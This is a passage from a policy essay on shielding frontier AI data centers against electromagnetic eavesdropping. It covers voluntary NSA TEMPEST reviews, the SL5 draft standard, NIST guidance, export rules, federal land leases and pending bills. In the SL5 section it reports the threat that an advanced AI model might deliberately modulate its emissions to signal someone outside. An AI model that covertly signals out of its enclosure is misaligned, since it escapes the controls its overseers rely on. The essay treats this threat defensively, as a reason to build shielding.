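The sixth term determines how far the review binds the lab. If the lab is free to ignore every finding, it gets expert advice, which may be all it wants. A duty to act on the findings, even a capped one, makes the review much more like the TEMPEST review of a government site.

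The fifth term may cause the most trouble inside the company, because the board would have to approve construction for reasons that most directors can't read. The cleared executive could vouch for those reasons, and a private firm could at least measure emissions before and after the work to check whether they had fallen.

### What the cryptography pause shows about informal requests

The government could also make a request without a formal agreement. It seems to have made such a request in 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to VandeHei, the administration asked the labs to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

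The dates of the reported pauses are unclear. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) cited reports that Anthropic paused in October and Google and OpenAI in November, all at the NSA's request. But it also put the order to stop at around the start of December, which conflicts with those dates. In its December 8 statement, the NSA said that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) pointed out that the NSA didn't say whether it had asked for a pause.

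If the reports are right, the NSA got at least some of the country's most competitive companies to stop valuable research without any public order. A phone call asking a lab to move some racks away from a road might work as well. But those companies had raised the problem themselves, which probably made them more willing to cooperate. A lab that had never thought about emanations might be slower to agree.

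An informal request would be a poor way to run a TEMPEST review. Outsiders can't establish what the NSA asked for in the cryptography case, who complied, or when the pause ends. A data center needs clearer terms because construction takes months, and someone has to pay for the work and check it afterward. Formal rules may also follow an informal request. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the NSA was considering compulsory clearances for sensitive AI cryptography work and a first look at significant findings. A lab that wants some say over the terms of a review is better off proposing an agreement early.

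### Objections to relying on consent

Nobody could enforce such an agreement. If a lab ignored the findings, the agency's main remedy would be to withdraw, which would not reduce the building's signal leakage. But a lab that invites a review already has a strong reason to act on the findings, because the weights are its main asset.

Labs may also face outside pressure. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* draws a comparison with reporting software flaws to the companies that can fix them. That practice began as voluntary cooperation and "gained teeth" only when buyers, insurers and auditors started to expect it. The same could happen with emanations, but more slowly, because an insurer can't base its prices on a report it isn't cleared to read.

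Participation would also be uneven. The Congressional Research Service warns that the June framework will have gaps if major developers decline to join, and voluntary reviews would have the same problem. The labs that volunteer may be the ones that already take security seriously, and a foreign intelligence service could target the others. This is a good reason not to rely on agreements alone, but they would still be useful, because each review protects the site it covers whatever the other labs do. Because there are few frontier labs, a handful of agreements would cover much of what a foreign intelligence service most wants. Publishing the names of the labs that have had a review would put some pressure on the rest.

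A lab's consent may be nominal, and this objection is harder to answer. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the June order "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). VandeHei compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. In the White House memorandum that offers help to willing companies, Trump also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policies. That same month, the government made Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model. A lab's managers would have all this in mind when an official suggested a visit.

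The agreement could provide that refusing a review, or leaving early, won't affect model testing or contracts. Officials might break this promise, and a lab would find that hard to prove. But a written term, unlike a promise made by phone, would give the lab something to show a court or a congressional committee. Pressure is also less of a concern for the review itself than for the countermeasures, and the spending limit caps the cost of those.

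The last objection concerns what the government would learn. A TEMPEST report on a building that leaks signals shows how to steal information from it, and the NSA's other main job is collecting foreign intelligence. Wheatley quotes the security expert Christopher Soghoian, who told Reuters that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". Even if the NSA never misused the report, someone could steal it. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about the June framework, which would put sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems.

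The lab can limit these risks. A CTTA needs information about walls, cables and parking lots, which is much less sensitive than the access to unreleased models that some labs already give the government. The agency can store each report separately instead of building a national list of weak sites, and it can destroy the measurements once the lab has fixed the problem. A lab that distrusts the NSA in particular can ask the Energy Department for a CTTA and bar the department from passing on the findings.

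## The SL5 draft standard and NIST's data center guidance

A lab without a government reviewer can build its data center to a published standard. A private draft standard for SL5 calls for TEMPEST countermeasures at sites that hold unclassified weights. But the lab's own security chief would approve the result, so a lab could follow the draft in full without having a TEMPEST review. NIST's draft guidance on AI data centers doesn't cover the building or mention emanations. Both documents are voluntary, though a contract or regulation could require either one.

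The security levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND. According to the talk *Security*, SL1 protects against amateurs at best, SL3 against criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 against a foreign state that has made the lab a priority target.

### What the SL5 draft asks for

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that started in March 2025, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. No later version appears to be public as of December. The task force thanks OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, among others, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse the text. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) with a lab in mind that is close to automating its own AI research. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts,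 several years and up to $1 billion.

The draft protects "covered models", meaning models that pass capability thresholds the lab sets for itself. Their weights stay in Weight Enclaves, isolated groups of machines that run only approved code and can send data out only slowly. Each enclave occupies a single building and belongs to a larger network that has no connection to outside networks. All the network's hardware, and every place from which people can use it, must be inside a Red Zone, a hardened area that meets the parts of ICD 705 (the SCIF directive) that suit the threat. Black Zones are areas with no network path to the protected information.

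Several of the requirements would limit emanations:

- radio-frequency shielding around every Red Zone
- dedicated power conditioning, so that nobody can work out what the machines are doing from the power line
- wired equipment only, with no wireless devices, cameras or microphones
- soundproofed walls, and no windows unless a safety code demands them
- shielded racks for the machines in Weight Enclaves that process covered models
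- hardened, alarmed conduits for all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even if the lab has encrypted it

The last of these goes further than the rules for SCIFs, which require such conduits only for unencrypted traffic. The requirements also extend well beyond the data hall. A researcher in a San Francisco office would need a shielded room to use the network.

The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. Thiergart and colleagues take this figure from an NSA specification for shielded enclosures. A drop of 100 decibels divides a signal's power by ten billion, the same loss as moving from 100 meters to 10,000 kilometers away in open air. Some links between modern AI chips use frequencies above 10 gigahertz, so the range may be too narrow.

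The draft gives two reasons for the racks. Foreign intelligence services can extract information from electromagnetic emissions, and an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its emissions to communicate with someone outside. TEMPEST usually deals with unintended signals, so it doesn't normally cover the second threat, but a metal enclosure weakens both kinds of signal. An antenna would also bypass the draft's main defense against theft, the limit on how fast data can leave an enclave by wire.

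### The borrowed TEMPEST rules

The draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalog, meaning it selects controls and adds instructions to them. It selects PE-19(1), the enhancement that ties protection against electromagnetic leakage to national policy. On its own, the enhancement would refer a lab to policies it mostly can't read. Thiergart and colleagues avoid this by instructing labs to apply the countermeasures in NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92 and follow the draft's own construction section.

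This is only a partial fix, because TEMPEST/1-92, the default standard in the Pentagon's emanations clause, is a test for equipment such as servers. An engineer who needed to know how to build a room would have to look elsewhere, most likely in the technical specifications for ICD 705, which the draft also cites. The draft links to copies of TEMPEST/1-92 and the NSA's shielding specification on private websites, so a lab that relied on them would have no official assurance that they were complete or current.

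The draft's zones have a similar weakness. TEMPEST installers keep RED equipment and wiring physically apart from BLACK, but the draft defines a Black Zone by its lack of a network path and allows Black Zones in the same building as Red ones. A signal can still travel along a shared water pipe. Shielding and filters should stop most such signals, but the draft sets no separation distances of its own for the rest.

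### Building it in from the start

Version 0.1 covers only the requirements that take years to meet, such as construction and new hardware. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. A lab could rewrite its software or retrain its guards in that time, but putting a continuous metal shell around a hall full of running servers would be much harder. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want TEMPEST countermeasures engineered into the building as far as practicable.

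A report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supports this. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich argue that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some can't be added later. They drew on interviews and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security.

Opinions differ on how hard retrofitting would be. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines defenses that inspectors could add to an existing site to verify a treaty. It argues that the cost of manufacturing the components doesn't rule out any of the defenses needed. That may be right, but a lab would also lose computing time while builders worked around its machines, and in a leased hall it would need the landlord's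 permission.

A lab could also start with a data center that only runs finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes such a design, which RAND says builders could construct today with proven technology. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those limits might be acceptable for a government service but not for a lab that changes its training code every day.

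### The lab as its own accreditor

The draft differs from the government's system mainly in who makes the decisions. It replaces classified information with "SL5-protected information" and a security clearance with the lab's own highest vetting level. The chief security officer or a site security manager accredits the facility, whereas the government accredits a real SCIF.

These substitutions remove the need for a government connection to the weights, which blocks most of the other routes. A lab could apply the draft now to a model that no agency has ever used. But the lab would decide which models to cover, which parts of ICD 705 apply and whether the building passes.

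The biggest loss for a lab without a CTTA, the government's TEMPEST specialist, is probably the chance of a finding that its site needs no countermeasures. A CTTA can compare the site with classified information about who is collecting signals and where, and may conclude that a wide fenced perimeter is enough. A lab without that information has to plan for the worst. MIRI's paper explicitly does so, assuming little about the best attackers except that they must obey the laws of physics. This is a sound way to design a defense, but it can lead to a lot of unnecessary metal shielding. The SL5 draft requires the same racks for an enclave beside a highway as for one in the middle of a thousand empty acres.

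The lab would also lack the government's classified test limits. It could pay a private firm to confirm that a rack weakens signals by 100 decibels, since that is a property of the rack, but the firm couldn't say whether the escaping signal is below the level the government considers safe. It probably is for a rack that good, so the limits would matter more to a lab that wanted to use cheaper shielding.

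Independence is another problem, because the chief security officer works for executives who want the hall open on time, and delaying a training run could cost far more than the officer's annual budget. Government reviews have a milder conflict, because the final say belongs to an official of the department that wants the facility. But a CTTA can be outside the project's chain of command, as the FAA's was, and has no stake in a product launch.

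Others would also have little reason to rely on a lab's self-accreditation. Intelligence agencies have a standard for using each other's accredited SCIFs, but a building that a lab had approved for itself wouldn't qualify. If the lab later wanted to do classified work there, the government would still have to accredit the space.

In return, the lab would gain speed and control. It wouldn't need a sponsor or a facility clearance, or have to wait for a CTTA to be available, and its security chief could approve a design change the same day. Its engineers could read every requirement they had to meet. The NSA wouldn't receive a report on the building's weak points. The lab could also apply the same rules in a leased hall or a foreign country, where US officials might have no right to enter.

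This seems a good trade for a lab still designing a building, because shielding that nobody from the government has checked is better than no shielding, and the lab can invite a reviewer later. The case for outside review is stronger for a finished building, because the lab is deciding whether to spend a lot of money fixing a problem it can't fully measure.

The two approaches can also work together. A lab's security officer could do the fieldwork, as Air Force base security offices do, and ask a CTTA to validate it under a voluntary agreement. That would take much less of the CTTA's time. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program that would include facility security, and such a program could reasonably go further and pay for CTTAs to visit labs.

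### Open questions in the draft

Thiergart and colleagues are candid about what they haven't settled. They ask whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, and what that implies for a site's actual security. Their other open questions about physical security are:

- which TEMPEST zone classification Red Zones should have
- whether shielded racks need the full NSA specification or a reduced one
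- whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building
- how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share

A site's TEMPEST zone rating largely determines how much protection its racks need. The rating reflects how much distance and walls weaken a signal before an eavesdropper could pick it up, so racks in a shielded hall with a wide controlled area around it may need much less protection of their own. The SL5 draft mentions fences and controlled areas as layers of security that should influence the choice of site, but its rack requirement is the same whether or not a site has them. Relaxing the requirement for sites that do would bring the standard closer to a real TEMPEST review, and would probably save more money than any other change to its emanation rules.

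NIST's workshop agenda (2026) lists a July 2026 presentation by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, on "AI705", an overlay on ICD 705 that covers emanation protection for AI data centers. The text doesn't appear to be public yet. A page from the research training program MATS, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, describes the task force's plans to publish AI705, revise the standard and build a prototype data center with frontier labs. Fellows who join the project may get to test its components in person. Measurements from a working prototype would help settle the question about racks, especially if they were published.

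### What NIST has written, and what it has left for later

NIST published its own draft, SP 800-239, on July 27, 2026. A law firm's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), says the draft carries out the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. They cover threats such as malicious prompts, corrupted training data, tampered firmware and dishonest employees, and recommend measures such as closer monitoring and tighter access controls.

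The SL5 draft standard covers only the computing environment. The site perimeter, the building and the systems that run power and cooling are "beyond the scope of this document", and a "correlative initiative" will cover them. The draft contains nothing on emanations or TEMPEST. It mentions side channels only briefly, as a risk between customers who share hardware and as a way to steal credentials from the small controllers that manage servers.

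Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. This would help against a dishonest data center operator. But as the SL5 draft points out, the processor still has to work on unencrypted data. It could therefore still emit signals that depend on the weights, so confidential computing may not replace shielding.

Guo and Tomlinson call the security framework for the entire data center an ongoing effort. Tomlinson, who works at CAISI, NIST's AI center, was listed to speak on an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" at the July workshop. CAISI doesn't seem to have published the framework, and nothing public indicates whether it will cover emanations.

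The workshop gives some reason for optimism. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* lists facility construction and physical security among the topics and names staff from the Pentagon's supercomputing program among the organizers. The agenda put Cosio's talk on emanation protection in a session that Tomlinson was to chair. CAISI's staff have therefore almost certainly heard the case for including emanations, though the agenda doesn't commit NIST to including them.

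Comments on SP 800-239 were due by September 25, 2026, and NIST doesn't appear to have published any. The comments are subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone can request them to see whether a lab or a security firm mentioned emanations.

NIST's omission is typical of civilian standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed how well widely used standards, including NIST's main catalogs, fit a data center that trains frontier models for a single owner. It found that current data center standards "rarely recommend sufficient emanations controls" outside classified settings. This is a judgment about the standards' contents, not evidence that anyone has stolen weights through emanations.

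The foundation recommends starting from the high baseline in SP 800-53 and adding an overlay for AI. A lab that took this advice would still have to add protection against emanations on its own, because the high baseline leaves out PE-19, the control that covers them. None of the near-term recommendations in the executive summary deals specifically with emanations.

IAPS is more concerned about side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets such as encryption keys from a machine's emissions or power use. Grunewald and Gershovich list these attacks among the neglected threats. They think today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended, but note that manufacturers' secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to check. They want NIST to develop a standard in phases, starting with current best practice and ending with protection against the most capable states. Governments could then cite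 the standard in procurement and export rules.

Grunewald and Gershovich argue that government should be involved because a lab bears only part of the harm from a theft. If a foreign government steals a model, the theft also damages national security and the lab's competitors, so the lab will tend to spend too little on prevention. This argument seems right to me, and it's a reason to doubt that a purely voluntary standard will be enough. But they concede that foreign attackers frequently breach high-security government systems, so government involvement doesn't guarantee security either.

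### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A contract is the quickest way to apply the SL5 standard. An agency could require a lab to meet it at every site where the lab trains a model for the government, and a large customer or investor could ask for the same. The standard's format helps because contracting officers already work with SP 800-53 controls. Contracts should specify a fixed version, since the task force expects to revise the current draft heavily.

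An agency that adopts the SL5 draft in a contract should also change the line about accreditation. As written, that line would leave the lab's chief security officer to decide whether the lab had complied. To get a TEMPEST review, the agency would have to name a CTTA as the accreditor, or at least require one to validate the result.

Regulation takes longer but covers more companies. For example, NIST has no power to impose SP 800-171 on contractors, but the CUI rules and the Pentagon's contract clauses made it compulsory for thousands of them. A CAISI framework could become compulsory in a similar way through section 1513, which requires the Pentagon to draw on NIST's 800 series for its AI security rules where feasible. If NIST included PE-19 in the framework, the Pentagon could adopt it with the rest; otherwise, Pentagon officials would have to add the requirement and defend it themselves.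 Advocates of emanation rules for AI data centers therefore have good reason to try to influence CAISI's text before it is final.

Insurers could make a standard a condition of coverage or offer lower premiums to labs that follow it. IAPS expects a standard to help companies show insurers how secure they are. A public standard has an advantage here over a TEMPEST review, because an insurer can read the requirement for 100 decibels and send an engineer to test whether a data center meets it. Insurers would probably want more than the word of a lab's own security chief, so they could create a market for private accreditors.

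In a negligence case, a court could also use a published standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires, though the standard usually wouldn't settle the question. A company can't excuse itself just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, even though most of the industry didn't supply them. But a judge would give little weight to a preliminary draft that no lab has fully adopted. A negligence suit also needs a plaintiff other than the lab who has suffered a loss, and the most obvious victim of stolen weights is the lab itself.

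Trade secret law may matter more for that reason. A lab that sues over stolen weights under the federal statute must show that it took "reasonable measures" to keep them secret. The best-known precedent on unusual spying, *E. I. du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), favors the lab. In that case, photographers took pictures of an unfinished chemical plant from an airplane. The Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, did not require DuPont to put a roof over the site to protect its secret, and said that companies needn't guard against espionage they couldn't anticipate or detect.

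Eavesdropping on emanations is hard to detect, but each new standard that describes the threat makes it harder for a lab to argue that it couldn't have anticipated the risk. A court would probably still not expect the lab to shield its data hall, but it might expect the lab to have considered doing so. A lab that decides against shielding should therefore keep a written record of its reasons.

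## Export controls, leases of federal land and new legislation

A lab that has no defense contract and doesn't want to volunteer might still have to accept a TEMPEST review if the government made one a condition of something the lab needed, such as an export license or a lease of federal land. In January 2025 the government used export rules to set security terms for storing model weights, but those terms didn't cover emanations or apply to sites in the United States, and it dropped them within four months. The government could quite easily require a review in a lease, but only at the leased site. Covering every important commercial site would take an act of Congress.

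### The AI diffusion rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which technology requires an export license. A license can carry conditions, and breaking a condition is itself a violation. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review license applications and can recommend conditions. The Defense Department could therefore propose a TEMPEST review as a condition, and it could lend a CTTA to carry out the review.

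In the AI diffusion rule, BIS (2025) required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. It made broad exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 other places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Those companies could even keep weights in most other countries without a license, if the storage site met terms such as these:

- the controls that the government's cloud security program, FedRAMP, requires for high-impact systems, plus nine others from NIST's SP 800-53 catalog
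- a yearly certificate of compliance from an outside assessor
- no windows in the server areas, and either constant guard patrols or an alarmed perimeter with a 15-minute response
- separate machines for the weights, and limits on how fast any connection could send data out
- vetting for everyone allowed inside without an escort

For walls, emergency exits and intrusion alarms, BIS referred to the U.S. Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), a manual for building rooms that hold the most tightly guarded secrets. The manual's TEMPEST section requires a CTTA to conduct or verify a review for each project. BIS didn't adopt that section or include PE-19, the control on electromagnetic leakage, among its nine extra controls, so a data center could have met every term without anyone considering emanations.

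BIS could have closed this gap by adding one line. It already required the operator to assess an adversary's capabilities, intentions and opportunities, which is a large part of a CTTA's work.

The storage terms also didn't apply inside the United States. The law firm Akin Gump's alert *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* describes them as conditions for foreign destinations that "pose heightened risks". No data center ever had to meet them. When BIS (2025) announced the rule, it gave companies 120 days to comply with most provisions and a year for the storage terms. On May 13, 2025, two days before the first deadline, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule.

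### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a single company. BIS can issue one without first publishing a draft or taking comments. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

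Two weeks later Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a license. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The dispute was about whether users could get around the models' limits on hacking, so the safeguards probably had nothing to do with buildings. Both models were available again on July 1.

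The letter showed how much pressure BIS can put on a lab. A company that stood to lose its two best products would probably agree to a TEMPEST review within days. The requirement might not even appear in a license. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now decides when labs may release their best models, though no statute clearly authorizes it to do so. It notes that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. As of October, officials had not published the framework for these decisions (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). If a TEMPEST review became an unwritten condition of release, the lab would have no formal decision to appeal.

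### Could a license condition cover a site that exports nothing?

Training a model in Ohio and storing its weights there isn't an export. The June letter also covered "in-country" transfers, but in the export rules that term means a transfer within a foreign country. If a spy captured the weights through emanations and sent them abroad, the spy would be exporting them but the lab probably wouldn't be, so the export rules give the lab no general duty to guard against eavesdroppers.

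BIS has a better route through the lab's foreign employees. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, unless the person is a US permanent resident. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that letting an employee work directly with model weights is probably a release. If BIS controlled a lab's weights again, the lab would need a license for many of its researchers, and BIS could make that license depend on the data hall's security.

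The lab could object that shielding a hall is unrelated to whether a Canadian engineer may work in it. BIS could reply that the control exists to keep the weights away from foreign intelligence services, and that a hall that leaks signals defeats that purpose. The lab's objection seems weaker if the license covers half the research staff than if it covers one engineer. BIS would also have to reverse its earlier policy, since the diffusion rule exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States and the 18 other places.

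BIS would have far more power if a foreign customer's use of a model also counted as an export, as the June letter assumed. Every lab that sells abroad would then need licenses for much of its business, and BIS could ask for almost any security measure in return. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely isn't an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests many members thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers has sued to overturn the June letter, arguing in part that Commerce exceeded its authority.

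A lab that challenged a TEMPEST condition in court couldn't simply argue that the condition was unreasonable, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export control law from the general statute on court review of agencies. The lab would have to show that BIS lacked the power to impose the condition or had violated the Constitution.

The law is much clearer when a lab wants to copy controlled weights to a data center overseas. BIS could make a TEMPEST review of the foreign site a condition of the export license. The threat may also be greater there. The CTTA would need the host government's permission to enter.

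WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) notes that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States may review foreign stakes in data center projects. The committee can require security measures before it clears a deal, but only to address a risk that the deal creates. It might require a TEMPEST review, for example, if the deal would give a foreign investor an office next to the data hall. The committee can also review some land purchases near listed military installations, but a lab's data center isn't one, so this power wouldn't normally stop a foreign buyer from buying the lot across the road.

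### Leasing land from the Energy Department

In April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 of its sites as possible locations for AI data centers. In July it chose four to offer first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It asked developers to propose data centers that they would pay for, build and run themselves. The Air Force has made similar offers at several bases.

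President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure called for security standards, including for model weights, at data centers on federal land. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025. A tenant's security duties now depend mainly on its lease, so a lab should read it as closely as it would a classified contract.

The Department of Energy's Order 470.6 on technical security covers TEMPEST and searches for hidden listening devices. It binds the department's offices and the contractors whose contracts include it, such as the companies that run the national laboratories. A private tenant that only rents land and keeps its own data there is neither, so the order doesn't apply to its data hall. The tenant might still encounter a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA) protecting one of the department's classified buildings nearby.

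The department has wide discretion over the terms of its leases, so it could require a TEMPEST review in a new one. Attaching Order 470.6 wouldn't be enough, because the national policy behind it applies to classified information and the tenant's weights are unclassified. The lease would have to state that the CTTA should treat the weights as if they were classified, and at what level, so that the CTTA could determine how much protection to ask for.

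A lease would also solve some problems that a Pentagon contract can't. The government would be the landlord, so nobody else would have to agree to a wider fence or a new parking rule. The review could also take place before construction.

Leasing federal land may also make the review easier to pass. The Pentagon's manual advises that a SCIF on a military installation in the United States normally needs only separation between its classified and unclassified equipment. A SCIF off base, or one that shares a wall with a private tenant, may need more. A data center deep inside a guarded reservation might therefore pass with few changes. But the government may prefer to lease plots on the edge of a site, outside the guarded fence, where a tenant would benefit much less.

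The tenant will often be a developer that rents the finished building to a lab, so the lease should require the developer to put the same terms in the sublease. The department can't add a review to a lease it has already signed unless the tenant agrees. A lab that doesn't want a review can build on private land, as most do. If a review seemed likely to delay construction, the department might drop it to attract tenants.

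### What a statute would need

Congress could require a review even if the lab wanted no license or lease. It has imposed security requirements on private sites before. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates security at commercial reactors. The Department of Homeland Security regulated security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack from 2007 until July 2023, when Congress let the program lapse. By then it covered about 3,200 plants. The last column of the table suggests how a law on emanations could work.

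| | Reactors | Chemical plants | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An NRC license | Enough of a listed chemical, and a finding of high risk | Storing the full weights of an advanced, unpublished model |
| Who reviews | NRC inspectors | Homeland Security inspectors | A CTTA |
| Standard | Defeat a defined attacking force | 18 performance standards | A maximum signal strength at the edge of the inspectable space |
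| Who pays | The operator, including most NRC costs | The owner for security, the government for inspections | The lab for new buildings, with government help for existing ones |
| How to appeal | A hearing, then a federal appeals court | A hearing in the department, then court | A cleared panel, then court |

The trigger should exclude models whose weights anyone can download, because shielding them would have no benefit. The diffusion rule also excluded them. A law would also need to authorize CTTAs to work at private sites and fund that work.

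A signal limit would let an AI lab choose between installing metal shielding and adding distance, for example by buying neighboring land. Similarly, officials in the chemical program couldn't reject a plant's security plan because it lacked a particular measure.

The limit would probably be classified, so the lab's engineers couldn't read it. Nuclear law partly solves this problem with Safeguards Information, a category of unclassified but protected details about a plant's security. People who need the information can see it after a background check, without a security clearance. Congress could create a similar category for the numbers that a data center's builders need, though the NSA might object that the numbers would reveal what it can detect.

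The NRC doesn't require reactor owners to design against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", because defending the country is the government's job. A TEMPEST law couldn't copy that exemption, since TEMPEST is almost entirely about defending against foreign governments. A lab could fairly ask why it should pay for a defense that a reactor owner doesn't, which is a good argument for sharing the cost with the government.

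For existing buildings, Congress could adapt the NRC's long-standing "backfit" rule. Before imposing a change on a finished plant, the NRC has had to show that the change would add substantial protection and justify its cost, unless it was necessary for adequate protection. Under a similar test, a lab would not have to tear out a working data hall to remove a slight risk.

### Bills that come close

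The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, comes closest. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would have to report theft of model weights. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks in which developers explain how they manage risk. The policy newsletter Policy Gradients reports that licensed outside organizations would vet the largest developers' safety practices, and that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

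The Under Secretary might be able to require every framework to address emanations. But the definition of catastrophic risk in Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers harm that a model helps to cause, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A foreign government that stole a model just to catch up with American labs might not cause such harm. The private organizations that vet developers also aren't CTTAs. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

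Other bills would do less for a data center:

- Sen. Mark Warner (2026) drafted a bill on testing frontier models before release, which counts exposure to "model theft or extraction attacks" as a weakness in an AI system. It is part of a wider package that King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes.
- A 2025 bill would make developers of the largest models join a government testing program and hand over their weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The government would then have to protect its own copy, but not the lab's.
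- A bipartisan Senate bill would have the NSA write a guide to protecting sensitive AI systems from theft and spying, ExecutiveGov reports. The NSA could include emanations, but labs wouldn't have to follow the guide.
- A 2026 House draft would have Congress's auditors examine how well labs protect their weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The audit would be useful even though it wouldn't impose any requirements. Congress has little public evidence about whether AI data centers leak anything worth stealing, and the auditors could ask about this. An older Senate bill, S. 5616, went further in one respect by including a section on cybersecurity standards for frontier developers (text on GovInfo), but it expired with the previous Congress.

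Congress could also start by putting one agency in charge of AI data centers. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) notes that these data centers aren't one of the 16 designated critical infrastructure sectors, so no single agency is responsible for them. It proposes making them the 17th, with federal baselines for physical and cyber security. Designation alone wouldn't authorize inspections of private buildings, but if Congress made the baselines binding, they could cover emanations.

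### Objections to a compulsory review

A CTTA who entered a lab's building without its consent would be conducting a search under the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun sales, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it refused to add hotels to the list. AI labs probably wouldn't qualify either. Congress could solve this by requiring a warrant when a lab refuses entry. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an inspector can get one by showing that the visit follows a neutral plan, and doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing.

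A CTTA might instead try to measure a building's signals from a public road. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Court let regulators photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant, but warned that using a device to pick up confidential conversations through the walls would be much more serious. A receiver that can recover information from a lab's servers looks more like that device than like a camera, so getting consent or a warrant is safer.

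Labs could also argue that the government was taking their property without paying for it. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that forcing a business to let outsiders onto its land can be a taking, but it made an exception for reasonable inspections tied to a license or permit. A law that made the review a condition of a permit for storing advanced weights would fit that exception better than a law that only gave inspectors a right to enter. An order to install filters or shielding resembles a building code requirement, which courts seldom treat as a taking.

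The First Amendment is less of an obstacle to a rule about buildings than to a rule about models, because a limit on stray signals applies regardless of a model's output. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free speech protections into any law that licenses them. The risk would come from a power to forbid training until a CTTA had approved the site, because an official could delay approval to punish a lab for the views in its model's output. Letting the lab go ahead after a firm deadline would remove most of that risk.

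Staffing may be harder to fix than any of the legal problems, because agencies already need their CTTAs for classified sites. Congress could ease the shortage by having agencies first review each site's plans and surroundings on paper, then send a CTTA only where an eavesdropper could plausibly get close enough to pick up emissions.

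## What a review would cost a lab and what it would protect

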